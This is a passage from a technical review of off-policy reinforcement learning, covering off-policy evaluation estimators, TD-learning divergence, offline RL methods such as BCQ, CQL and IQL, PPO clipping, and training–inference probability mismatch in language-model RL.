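where E_D averages over the data and E_π over the target policy's discounted distribution. This is the least-squares objective of Kanamori and colleagues, and its second term again needs target samples. To avoid them, DualDICE writes x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from π. When averaged over the target policy's trajectories, the second part of x at each step cancels the first part at the next step, which leaves only the start:

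E_π[x(s, a)] = (1 − γ) E[ν(s₁, a₁)].

This needs only starting states, plus actions that we can sample from the target policy. DualDICE still requires the data distribution to include every state–action pair that the target policy would reach, and the ratio of each pair's probability under the target policy to its probability in the data must stay below some constant C. Nachum and colleagues bound the mean squared error by the sum of three terms. The first reflects how well the chosen functions can represent the solution, the second reflects imperfect optimisation, and the third shrinks like 1/√N for N recorded steps.

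A state ratio can also correct a fitted value function. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines the two in an estimate that is accurate if either of them is. The combination has the form

(1 − γ) E₁[V̂(s)] + E_b[w(s) ρ(a|s)(r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s))].

If w is exact, the balance equation makes all the V̂ terms cancel. If V̂ is exact, the weighted average of the expression in brackets is zero even when w is wrong.

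### How the estimators compare

In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) tested 33 estimators in eight environments, with trajectories of 2 to 1,000 steps. They counted how often each estimator's error was within 10% of the lowest. The table shows four of the six estimators they recommend.

| Estimator | Near the best | Conditions that suit it |
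|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation | 30.0% | Severely misspecified models |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 23.7% | Random environments, very different policies |
| State-distribution ratio | 19.0% | Long tasks, similar policies, a good kernel |
| Self-normalised per-decision weighting | 4.7% | Short tasks, similar policies |

Fitted Q evaluation learns Q̂ by repeated regression and uses no ratios. MAGIC, from *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016), uses doubly robust estimation for the first part of a trajectory and the fitted values for the rest, and combines the estimates from several switching points. Thomas and Brunskill reported that earlier weighting estimators often did no better than a fitted model of the environment, while their new estimators often outperformed it, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

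No estimator was consistently best, and even the one with the best overall result in the table was far from the top in most conditions. Every kind of estimator did worse on long trajectories, especially those that use products of ratios. When the behaviour policy was unknown and poorly estimated, weighting and doubly robust methods did worse than simple value fitting. The state-ratio method did well in small environments, but a suitable kernel was hard to find when the inputs were images. The study did not include DualDICE or its successors.

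Later comparisons do not establish that state-ratio methods are better. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2021) found that a value function learned by a deep network beat every state-ratio method in every simulated robot task when there was little data and the behaviour policy was very random. On Atari games, the learned values were stable but biased, which increased their error.

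The state-ratio methods also vary widely in accuracy. Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, compared DualDICE with two successors, GenDICE and BestDICE, in six simulated environments. In the simplest, the mean squared error was 0.004 for BestDICE, 0.12 for DualDICE and 1.78 for GenDICE. GenDICE had the lowest error of the three in another environment, where the agent could see only part of the state. The researchers' own method, which fits a value function, had the lowest error in five of the six environments. Someone with only recorded data cannot compute these errors, so it is hard to know in advance which method to trust.

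### When the records do not cover the target policy

If the records cover everything the target policy might do but the state ratio has no upper limit, an accurate estimate is still possible with enough data. Chen and colleagues describe a result by Mehrabi and Wager for a doubly robust estimator with capped state ratios. The estimator converges at the usual rate if the ratio's second moment is finite and more slowly otherwise. In the slower case, no method has a better worst-case rate under the same general assumptions.

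If the records contain no examples of some actions the new policy would take, the data determine its value only within bounds. Suppose a new rule would give 10% of patients a dose that doctors never prescribed. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and the average for the other 90% of patients, estimated from the records, is 0.7. Those patients contribute 0.63 to the rule's value, and the remaining 10% contribute between 0 and 0.1, so the value lies between 0.63 and 0.73. More records from the same doctors would not narrow this range.

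Assuming that average outcomes change smoothly can narrow the bounds. If patients like these have an average outcome of 0.6 at the nearest recorded dose, and the new dose can change that average by at most 0.1, the policy's value lies between 0.68 and 0.70. Chen and colleagues describe a general version by Khan and colleagues, which limits how quickly average outcomes can change between similar cases. Two linear programs then find the lowest and highest values consistent with the limit and the data, which are the narrowest bounds the assumption allows.

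Actions missing from the data create more uncertainty about a policy's value when there are many steps. Suppose that at each of 20 visits, the target policy has a 10% chance of choosing a dose that isn't in the data. Only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its trajectories then contain no such dose. If the total return lies between 0 and 1, the upper and lower bounds on the policy's expected return are about 0.88 apart without further assumptions.

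A gap in support at a single step means that no density ratio exists for the full set of the target policy's trajectories, but the two trajectory distributions can overlap. In the example with 20 visits, the 12% of trajectories with only recorded doses can occur under both policies. Weighting can still estimate how much the covered trajectories contribute to the expected return. Chen and colleagues state that such a gap makes the distributions mutually singular, which means that some set of trajectories has probability 1 under one policy and 0 under the other, but this is not true in general.

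## Learning values from data the policy did not gather

Fitted Q evaluation avoids products of ratios by using regression, but regression needs labels. The natural label for a state is the return the target policy would earn from there, which another policy's records usually do not contain. Temporal-difference (TD) learning builds a label from one recorded step and the model's own estimate of what follows:

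label for V(s) = r + γV(s′),

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Training one value estimate towards a label that contains another is known as bootstrapping.

Under ordinary covariate shift, the model's bad predictions in regions with little data do not affect the source labels, which are correct apart from noise. With bootstrapping, a bad prediction at s′ enters the label for s, so the error can spread to states with plenty of data. More data on s does not correct the error, because the model just fits the wrong label more closely.

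### A two-state example

Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, give an example in which off-policy learning makes the value estimates grow forever. State A leads to state B, and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The model has a single parameter θ and estimates the value of A as θ and B as 2θ. It is correctly specified, since θ = 0 gives the true values.

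Each TD update adds to θ the amount

α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s)) × (change in V(s) per unit of θ),

where α is the step size. The last factor is 1 for A and 2 for B. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, an update on the step from A to B changes θ to

θ + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 2θ − θ) × 1 = 1.08θ.

If θ starts at 10 and the learner updates only on this step, θ reaches about 22,000 after 100 updates. Each update raises the estimate for A but raises its label, 1.8θ, by more, so the gap between them keeps growing. A smaller step size slows the growth but does not stop it.

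Ordinary regression on A alone would work, because the correct label is 0 and θ would shrink to 0, which also gives the right value for B. The classical result that a correctly specified model needs no weights therefore does not hold for bootstrapping.

### Updating states as often as the policy visits them

Suppose the policy stays in B once it gets there. An update on B changes θ to

θ + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 2θ − 2θ) × 2 = 0.96θ.

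If the policy starts in A and runs for ten steps, the learner makes one update on A and nine on B. These updates multiply θ by 1.08 × 0.96⁹, or about 0.75, so repeated runs shrink θ toward zero. With a small step size, θ shrinks whenever fewer than a third of the updates are on A.

An agent that follows the target policy can't repeatedly update A without also updating B. If its estimate for B is too high, the rewards that follow are lower than predicted, and the estimate falls. In off-policy data, the behaviour policy may leave B by an action the target policy would never take, and that step gives no evidence about whether the estimate is correct.

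In the full example, the behaviour policy moves to A or B with equal probability, while the target policy always moves to B. The action ratio is 2 for a move to B and 0 for a move to A. Multiplying each update by this ratio corrects for the choice of action, but A and B still get equal numbers of updates. Starting from θ = 10, an update on A would raise θ to 11.6 and an update on B would lower it to 9.2, so θ still grows over time.

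Leemon Baird published other examples of divergence in 1995. In the best known, several states lead to one final state. The learner updates every state equally often, although the policy would spend nearly all its time in the final one.

In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) explained why TD learning diverges on such examples but often works elsewhere. They proved that with a linear model and suitable step sizes, TD learning converges if states are sampled as often as they occur in the long run under the policy. A shorter version of the paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, shows that for any other sampling frequencies, there is an environment and a linear model for which the simplest form of TD learning diverges.

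The proof treats learning as two repeated steps: computing new labels and fitting the model to them. The first step multiplies the error by at most γ, if the error is averaged over states using the policy's long-run frequencies. The second step does not increase the error if the fit weights states by the same frequencies. With other weights, the fit can increase the error by more than the first step reduces it. In the two-state example, each round of computing labels and fitting them by least squares, with A and B weighted equally, multiplies θ by 1.08, even with unlimited data.

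Convergence does not guarantee accuracy. If the linear model cannot represent the true values, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's bound allows an error up to 1/(1 − γ) times that of the best linear fit, or ten times when γ = 0.9.

With off-policy data, weights can make up for the wrong frequencies. State-distribution ratios would do this if the learner knew them, and products of action ratios are too noisy over long runs. Sutton and colleagues proposed emphatic weighting, which multiplies each update by ρₜFₜ, where ρₜ is the action ratio and

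Fₜ = 1 + γρₜ₋₁Fₜ₋₁, with F₀ = 1.

The average weight on a state is then the discounted number of visits it would get if the agent switched to the target policy at a random moment in the data. In the example, A's average weight is 0.5, because half of the moments are in A and the target policy never returns there. B's is 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9.5. A therefore gets 5% of the total weight, well below a third, so θ shrinks on average.

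Sutton and colleagues proved that emphatic weighting makes the average update stable for any linear model, provided the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action the target policy might take. *Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (Mahmood, Yu and colleagues, 2015) summarises this result and Yu's later proof of convergence. The weights can still be very noisy. In the two-state example, F averages 10 but has infinite variance. Ten moves to B in a row, which happen about once in a thousand tries, raise it above 800. The proofs also do not cover neural networks. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear model that diverges even on the policy's own data, though they called it somewhat contrived.

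### Offline reinforcement learning and overestimated actions

Offline reinforcement learning aims to learn a good policy from a fixed dataset, without collecting more data. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) studies it for chemical reactors, where running a half-trained controller would be dangerous and expensive.

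Many offline methods build on Q-learning, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Its label is

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The maximum covers every possible action in s′, including actions that never appear in the data for that state. It tends to select actions whose values the model overestimates. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 5, and the estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest averages about 6.5. If this happens at every step and γ = 0.9, the overestimates add up to about 14.

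An agent that can act will try an overvalued action, get less reward than expected, and correct its estimate, but an offline learner never gets this feedback.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how much damage this can do. They used DDPG, a method in which one network estimates Q and another learns to choose actions with high estimates. One DDPG agent gathered data on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, and a second learned only from that data. There were three versions of the experiment:

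- **Final buffer:** The first agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise, N(0, 0.5), added to its actions. The second then learned from all the recorded steps.
- **Concurrent:** Both agents trained at the same time on the same growing dataset for a million steps, but only the first chose actions, with noise of N(0, 0.1).
- **Imitation:** A fully trained agent supplied a million steps of expert behaviour.

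In all three versions of the experiment, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that gathered the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. In the concurrent version, the gap appeared in every trial, even though both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. In the imitation version, the offline agent soon began to prefer actions the expert had not taken.

Fujimoto and colleagues also give a small example in which perfect demonstrations lead to a bad policy. An agent earns 1 for action a₁ in state s₀ and nothing otherwise. The best policy alternates between a₁ in s₀ and a₀ in s₁, which leads back to s₀. The data contain only these two steps. With γ = 0.9, a method that generalises each action's value across states assigns a₁ a value of 5.26 and a₀ 4.74, so it also chooses a₁ in s₁, where that action earns nothing.

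A larger dataset may not help. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained another standard method on expert data from HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner. The method's actual returns were negative while its value estimates were hugely positive, and adding data did not eliminate the difference.

### Keeping unseen actions out of the labels

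One remedy is to stay close to the behaviour policy. Fujimoto and colleagues' batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) trains a generative model to produce actions like those in the data for a given state. It samples several candidates, adjusts each by at most Φ, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The method is close to behaviour cloning with one candidate and Φ = 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning when candidates and adjustments are unlimited.

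Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in deterministic environments with a finite number of states, a simpler version of BCQ finds the best policy that uses only recorded state–action pairs, if the data consist of complete trajectories. That policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy, and it can combine good parts of different trajectories. In the Hopper experiments and similar tasks, BCQ was the only method tested that always matched or beat the behaviour policy. In an additional task, the data were 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and noisily otherwise, and BCQ did much better than that expert. Cloning did best when the expert's actions had no added noise.

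Staying close to a bad behaviour policy can be too restrictive. If the behaviour policy picks each of four actions a quarter of the time, a policy that resembles it must also act at random, even if the data show which action is best. Kumar and colleagues' method, BEAR, only requires that the policy avoid actions whose probability under the behaviour policy is below some threshold, so the policy could always choose the best of the four. Since the behaviour policy is usually unknown, BEAR approximates this rule by limiting the difference between the average kernel features of the policy's actions and those of the recorded actions. Kernel mean matching minimises the same kind of difference. Kumar and colleagues found that BEAR did better than BCQ on data from mediocre policies.

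Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead lowers the estimated values of unseen actions. It adds a penalty to the training loss, which in a common version is the average over the data of

log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action).

The first term is a smooth version of the maximum, so reducing it mostly lowers the highest estimates. The second term raises the estimates for recorded actions. Suppose a state has one recorded action with an estimate of 5 and one unseen action with an estimate of 8. The penalty's gradient pushes the unseen action's estimate down and the recorded action's estimate up, each with a strength of 0.95. But CQL also lowers the estimate for an unseen action that really is better.

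Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates unseen actions during training. As Durkin and colleagues explain, it fits a state value V(s) to the estimates Q(s, a) of recorded actions, using a squared error weighted by τ when Q is above V and by 1 − τ when Q is below. If two equally common actions have values of 0 and 10, then V is 5 for τ = 0.5 and 9 for τ = 0.9. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest value among the recorded actions. Q is then trained towards r + γV(s′), which requires no maximum over actions.

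IQL obtains a policy by cloning the recorded actions with weights exp(β(Q − V)), where β controls how strongly the policy favours good actions. With β = 1, an action whose value is 2 above V has a weight of about 7.4. These weights depend on estimated value, not on a density ratio.

### Benchmark results

Recent papers mostly report that these methods score higher than cloning, and that newer ones score higher still. The table gives results from three 2026 papers: *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces BFQ; *ISEP*; and *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation*, which introduces CQ2L. All three use D4RL, a standard collection of datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores about 100.

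| Task | Cloning | CQL | IQL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking and running, average | 53.8 | – | 73.2 | 92.8 (BFQ) |
| Robot hand turning a pen, two datasets | 32.1 | 57.1 | 75.5 | 82.7 (ISEP) |
| Hopper, data from a partly trained agent | – | 92.4 | 89.6 | 101.8 (CQ2L) |

Tuning may explain part of these gaps. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms on 114 datasets, trying up to about 200 settings for each algorithm on each dataset. The tuned versions did much better than the original implementations with published settings, and tuning moved IQL ahead of BCQ. Cloning, which often ranks near the bottom of such comparisons, ranked around the middle on continuous control.

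No algorithm did best on every kind of task and data. ACT, an imitation method that predicts several actions at a time, came first overall on continuous control, but IQL had the highest typical score on data from reinforcement-learning agents, and BCQ did best on data from scripted controllers. CQL came last on continuous control but third on Atari games, behind two forms of cloning. BCQ did poorly on Atari, although *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) had found it the best of the methods tested there on data from a single behaviour policy.

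The choice of datasets can also change which algorithm ranks first. When Omi and colleagues drew random sets of 10 to 15 continuous-control datasets, about as many as earlier papers used, the top algorithm differed from the overall winner 20–25% of the time. They scored each policy by running it in a simulator for 100 episodes. Someone with only recorded data can't tune this way and would have to rely on off-policy evaluation.

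### How much coverage is enough

Theorists measure how well a dataset covers a task by its concentrability, the smallest C such that

ν(s, a)/μ(s, a) ≤ C

for every state–action pair and every distribution ν that some policy could produce at some step. Here μ is the distribution of the data, so C is an upper limit on a density ratio, as in the theory of covariate shift, but it has to hold for all policies at once.

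*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) argues that this requirement is often too strong. Suppose the behaviour policy picks a good action 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time. A policy that always picks the bad action makes C at least 100, although nobody needs an accurate estimate of that policy's value. If ten such choices in a row each lead to a new state, C can reach 100¹⁰.

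Kumar and colleagues therefore consider only a restricted set of policies Π, and use a version of C that averages over time. They bound the eventual average error in value by

γ/(1 − γ)² × [C(Π) × δ + ((1 − γ)/γ) × α(Π)].

Here δ is the average error in fitting the bootstrapped labels under the worst allowed policy in each state, and α(Π) measures the loss from excluding better policies. Allowing more policies raises C(Π) and lowers α(Π), which is the trade-off behind BEAR's threshold. The bound is loose for long tasks because its leading factor is 90 for γ = 0.9 and 9,900 for γ = 0.99.

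A good model class cannot make up for poor coverage. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that without a limit on C, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy from a reasonable amount of data. Suppose only one sequence of 20 yes-or-no choices earns a reward, and the data come from random choices. Only about one trajectory in a million earns the reward, so a dataset of 10,000 trajectories usually contains no reward and cannot show which sequence earns it.

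Good coverage is not enough if the model class cannot represent a good value function, and even a correct model with good coverage can fail. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) assumes that a linear model can represent the true values and that the data vary enough to determine all its parameters. Under these assumptions, least squares works well for a one-step task, but for longer tasks the number of examples any algorithm needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. When least squares is repeated backward from the last step, the error can grow at each step. Growth of 8% per step multiplies the error by about 2,200 over 100 steps.

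That result uses a weaker kind of coverage than a bound on C. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) confirms a conjecture from the 2019 paper by proving that even a bounded C and a model class containing the true value function are not enough in general. In supervised learning, a correct model and a bounded density ratio are enough for Ma and colleagues' guarantees.

Many positive results add a condition called completeness: for every value function in the model class, the labels it produces must also form a function in the class. The two-state example violates this condition because the estimates θ and 2θ produce labels of 1.8θ for both states, but the estimates for A and B are equal only when θ = 0. A separate parameter for each state would restore completeness. Allowing only θ = 0 would also restore it, so adding functions to a complete class can make it incomplete. In ordinary regression,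 adding functions to the class can never make the best available fit worse.

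## Updating a policy while its data distribution moves

An agent that can act can gather new data, but each update to its policy makes the data it already has slightly out of date. It could discard the data after one update, but it would then have to gather much more, and gathering data is often the slowest part of training. Many methods therefore use each batch for several updates and try to keep the policy close to the one that gathered the batch.

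### Why updates must be small

The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in the same state. Kakade and Langford showed in 2002 how the advantages under an old policy π give the expected return J of any new policy π′:

J(π′) = J(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d_π′(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A_π(s, a),

where d_π′ is the new policy's discounted state distribution. The agent has no data from this distribution until it runs the new policy. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, use the old policy's states instead. Their method, TRPO, maximises a surrogate for the return:

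L(π′) = J(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × E_π[(π′(a|s)/π(a|s)) × A_π(s, a)],

where E_π is an average over the old policy's states and actions. The ratio corrects the action probabilities, as in off-policy evaluation, but nothing corrects the state distribution. At π′ = π, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true return, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other.

A large step can do the opposite. Suppose the delivery robot's old policy turns left at a junction nine times in ten and always drives slowly. Driving slowly earns 1 in the left corridor and 2 in the right, so the old policy earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 per trip. Driving fast earns 2 in the left corridor but −2 in the right, where it causes collisions. A new policy turns right eight times in ten and always drives fast. To the old return, the surrogate adds 0.7 for turning right more often and 0.9 × 1 −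 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 for driving fast, which gives a predicted return of 2.3. The true return is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1.2. The surrogate is wrong because it calculates the effect of driving fast as if 90% of trips still used the left corridor.

If the robot moves each action probability only a fraction α of the way to its new value, the surrogate is 1.1 + 1.2α and the true return is 1.1 + 1.2α − 3.5α². At α = 0.1, the true return rises from 1.1 to 1.185, but above α = 0.34 it falls below 1.1.

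The gap between the surrogate and the truth grows with the square of the step in general too. Schulman and colleagues proved that

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4εγα²/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute advantage, and α is the largest amount of probability that the update moves between actions in any state. The true return can fall short of the surrogate by at most an amount proportional to α².

This bound guarantees improvement only for tiny steps. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the penalty is 39,600α², while the surrogate gain is at most 200α, so α must be below about 0.005. TRPO takes larger steps by replacing the penalty with a limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the old policy's states. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved that this limit also caps how much a step can reduce the return, and noted that the steps usually improve the policy in practice.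 But the average gives little weight to states that the old policy rarely visited, such as the robot's right corridor.

### Clipping the ratio

TRPO's constrained optimisation is complicated to run on large networks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a simpler method, PPO, which changes the objective instead of adding a constraint. With r = π′(a|s)/π(a|s), each recorded step contributes

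min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A),

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint, and c is usually 0.2.

Suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5, and the action's advantage is 2. Raising the probability to 0.6 makes r = 1.2 and increases the objective from 2 to 2.4. Raising it to 0.7 makes r = 1.4, but the objective stays at 2.4, so the gradient from this action no longer raises the probability beyond 0.6. If the advantage is −2 and updates on other data have raised the probability to 0.7, the minimum is the unclipped value, −2.8, and the gradient still lowers the probability.

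Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with c = 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best KL penalty averaged 0.74, and the ratio objective with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39.

However, clipping limits the incentive to change the ratio but does not limit the ratio itself (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports ratios above 4 on almost all of its tasks, although the upper clipping limit was 1.2. A clipped step contributes no gradient, but updates for other steps change the same network and can push the clipped step's ratio further outside the range.

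Even a ratio within the range does not limit the KL divergence. Suppose the old policy assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to three actions, and the recorded action is the first. If the new policy assigns them 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the recorded action's ratio is 1, but the KL divergence of the old policy from the new one is infinite.

A fixed clipping range also restricts rare actions much more than common ones, which *BandPO* (2026) identifies as a problem in language models. With c = 0.2, if a word starts with a probability of 0.001, the objective stops rewarding increases once the probability reaches 0.0012. For a word that starts at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, so clipping never restricts an increase.

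### When changing data damages the network

Constantly changing data can also reduce a network's ability to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, using two types of network for the robot tasks. They tracked how many dimensions it took to capture 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer's output. This number eventually fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of robot task and network. Making more passes over each batch of data sped up the decline, and performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks.

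After a collapse, most neurons in the layer were inactive, and the network gave the same nearly uniform action probabilities in every state. It had also lost much of its ability to fit new targets, so further training could not repair it. Clipping did not prevent collapse, because when different states produce almost the same features, an update for one state changes the policy in the others, including states where clipping has removed the gradient. Importance weights do not address this problem either, because they only rebalance the current batch and the damage is in the network. Penalising abrupt changes in the network's internal features made collapse less severe.

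### Why two engines disagree about the same text

When reinforcement learning trains a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It generates several responses to each prompt, scores them (for example, by checking the answer to a maths problem), and subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score. Dividing this difference by the group's standard deviation gives the advantage for every token in the response. If two of eight responses are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. The update then uses PPO's clipped ratio. Many systems add a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, partly to stop it from exploiting flaws in the reward.

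Most systems run two programs with the same parameters: an inference engine that generates text quickly and a training engine that computes gradients. The two engines give slightly different probabilities to the same token because they add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, (256 + 1) + 1 equals 256 because the format cannot represent 257, but 256 + (1 + 1) equals 258. The order can also vary within one engine, depending on how many texts it processes at once. The data are therefore off-policy even before the first update.

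Numerical differences between the training and inference engines affect mixture-of-experts models most. Layers in these models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, and the change affects every later layer. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a 24-layer model. The two engines chose the same experts in every layer for only 8% of the tokens checked. Differences in log probability between the engines had a standard deviation of 0.336, compared with 0.079 for a similar model without experts. For tokens where all the choices agreed, the standard deviation was still 0.240, perhaps because routing had differed earlier in the text.

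### Ways to correct the mismatch

Let p be the training engine's probability for a generated token and q the inference engine's. Exact weighting multiplies the token's contribution to the gradient by k = p/q, which can be very large when the engines disagree sharply. There are several alternatives:

- Truncation uses min(k, C), often with C = 2, and accepts some bias in return for less noise.
- Masking gives a token zero weight if k falls outside a fixed interval.
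- Sequence-level weighting multiplies the ratios of all the tokens in a response, then caps the product or drops the response if the product is too extreme.
- Higher numerical precision reduces the mismatch itself. The float16 format keeps more digits than bfloat16 (it can represent 257), although it covers a narrower range.
- Routing replay records which experts the inference engine chose and makes the training engine use the same ones.

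Some mismatch remains with either method, because the engines can still select different experts at greater precision, and routing replay does not remove ordinary rounding differences.

Developers sometimes accept more mismatch to generate text faster. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated text with 8-bit numbers while training with 16-bit ones. This made generation 10–20% faster for a dense model with eight billion parameters. With truncation at 2, accuracy stayed close to that of a run using 16 bits throughout, but without truncation it was noticeably lower. In a mixture-of-experts model, the mismatch grew during training even with 16-bit generation. Keeping the router at 16 bits while using 8 bits elsewhere reduced the mismatch, and raising the router to 32 bits reduced it only slightly more.

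### A cap that depends on the token's probability

Yu and colleagues separate the engines' disagreement from the token's own probability. They measure the disagreement by the displacement ε (not the ε in the TRPO bound), which is the difference between the two engines' log odds:

ε = log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)).

Rearranging this gives

k = p + (1 − p) × exp(ε).

The same displacement therefore changes the weight more when p is small. If exp(ε) = 4, a token with p = 0.1 gets a weight of 3.7, while one with p = 0.99 gets a weight of 1.03.

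Yu and colleagues measured the displacement factor exp(ε) on about 511,000 tokens after training a mixture-of-experts model. Its mean was 7.07, but its second moment was 9.2 million. A single token with a factor of about 2.2 million could produce that second moment, so another sample could give a very different figure. The weights are much less extreme because the largest displacements tend to occur where 1 − p is small. The second moment of (1 − p) × exp(ε), the part of the weight that can become large, was 22.9. Even so, exact weighting made the researchers' bound on the gradient's error more than 20 times as large as it was without weights.

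In the same model before training, the spread of ε varied by a factor of less than two between unlikely and near-certain tokens, while the spread of log k varied by a factor of about 320,000. Yu and colleagues therefore cap exp(ε) at 1 + λ for every token, which is equivalent to using the weight

min(k, 1 + λ(1 − p)).

With the default λ = 2.3, the cap is 3.07 at p = 0.1 and 1.023 at p = 0.99. In the example with exp(ε) = 4, this cap slightly reduces both weights, while a fixed cap of 2 would cut the first from 3.7 to 2 and leave the second unchanged. For near-certain tokens, where 1 − p is below 0.005, the method uses 0.005 instead so that rounding in the stored probabilities doesn't affect the cap.

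The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training three mixture-of-experts models, each with three random seeds.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact weighting | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Truncation at a fixed cap | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Masking outside an interval | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
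| Capping the product over a response | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| Training in float16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Cap that depends on p | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

The new cap performed best on all three models, but it beat the best alternative tested by only 0.4 to 0.7 points, which is similar to the variation between seeds. The comparison did not include routing replay.

Variations tested on Qwen1.5-MoE had larger effects. A fixed cap of 1.13 truncated about as many tokens as the new cap, but accuracy fell to 8.9%, compared with 28.9% for the untrained model. The fixed cap mainly affects unlikely tokens, where the weights vary most. Accuracy fell to 6.0% when the largest weights were capped and the smallest were also raised.

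Yu and colleagues stress that token weights correct the probability of the next token given the preceding text, but not how often the model would produce that text. TRPO's surrogate likewise leaves the state distribution uncorrected, and here the state is the preceding text. An exact correction would require multiplying the ratios of all earlier tokens, which brings back the exponential noise of trajectory weighting. If the ratios are independent and each has a second moment of 1.01, their product over 1,000 tokens has a second moment of about 21,000.

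### Training with no mismatch at all

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides a baseline for measuring how much damage remains after a correction, which comparing corrections with one another does not show. The baseline is an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. It uses the same model code as the training engine and computes every sum in the same order regardless of batch size, which makes it somewhat slower.

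The first experiments used only one update per batch and no clipping, so the mismatch was the only difference between the runs. With an ordinary inference engine, a mixture-of-experts model improved at first but began to get worse after step 280. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matching engine, the score reached 0.534.

A model with 1.7 billion parameters and no experts also failed, so a small mismatch can still be harmful. In GRPO training with several updates per batch, the reward stayed around 0.93 with the matching engine. With an ordinary engine, the result depended on which probabilities went into the denominator of PPO's ratio. When the training engine recomputed them, the reward fell to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and then collapsed to nearly zero after about 1,665 steps. When the system used the inference engine's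 recorded probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse completely.

Using the recorded probabilities makes the ratio correct, but the gradient still comes from the training engine, so an update may have a different effect in the inference engine. In a short test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update (for example, down when the advantage was positive), but none did with the matching engine.

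The correction that came closest to the matching engine both truncated each token's weight and rejected whole responses whose total mismatch was too large. Yu and colleagues tested token-level and sequence-level corrections separately but not this combination.

### How much stale data training can tolerate

Generating text can take around 80% of the time in each round of training, according to a system study that Qiu and colleagues cite. Developers therefore have a strong reason to make more updates per batch or to run generation and training in parallel. Both make the data stale, because the model keeps changing after it generates the text.

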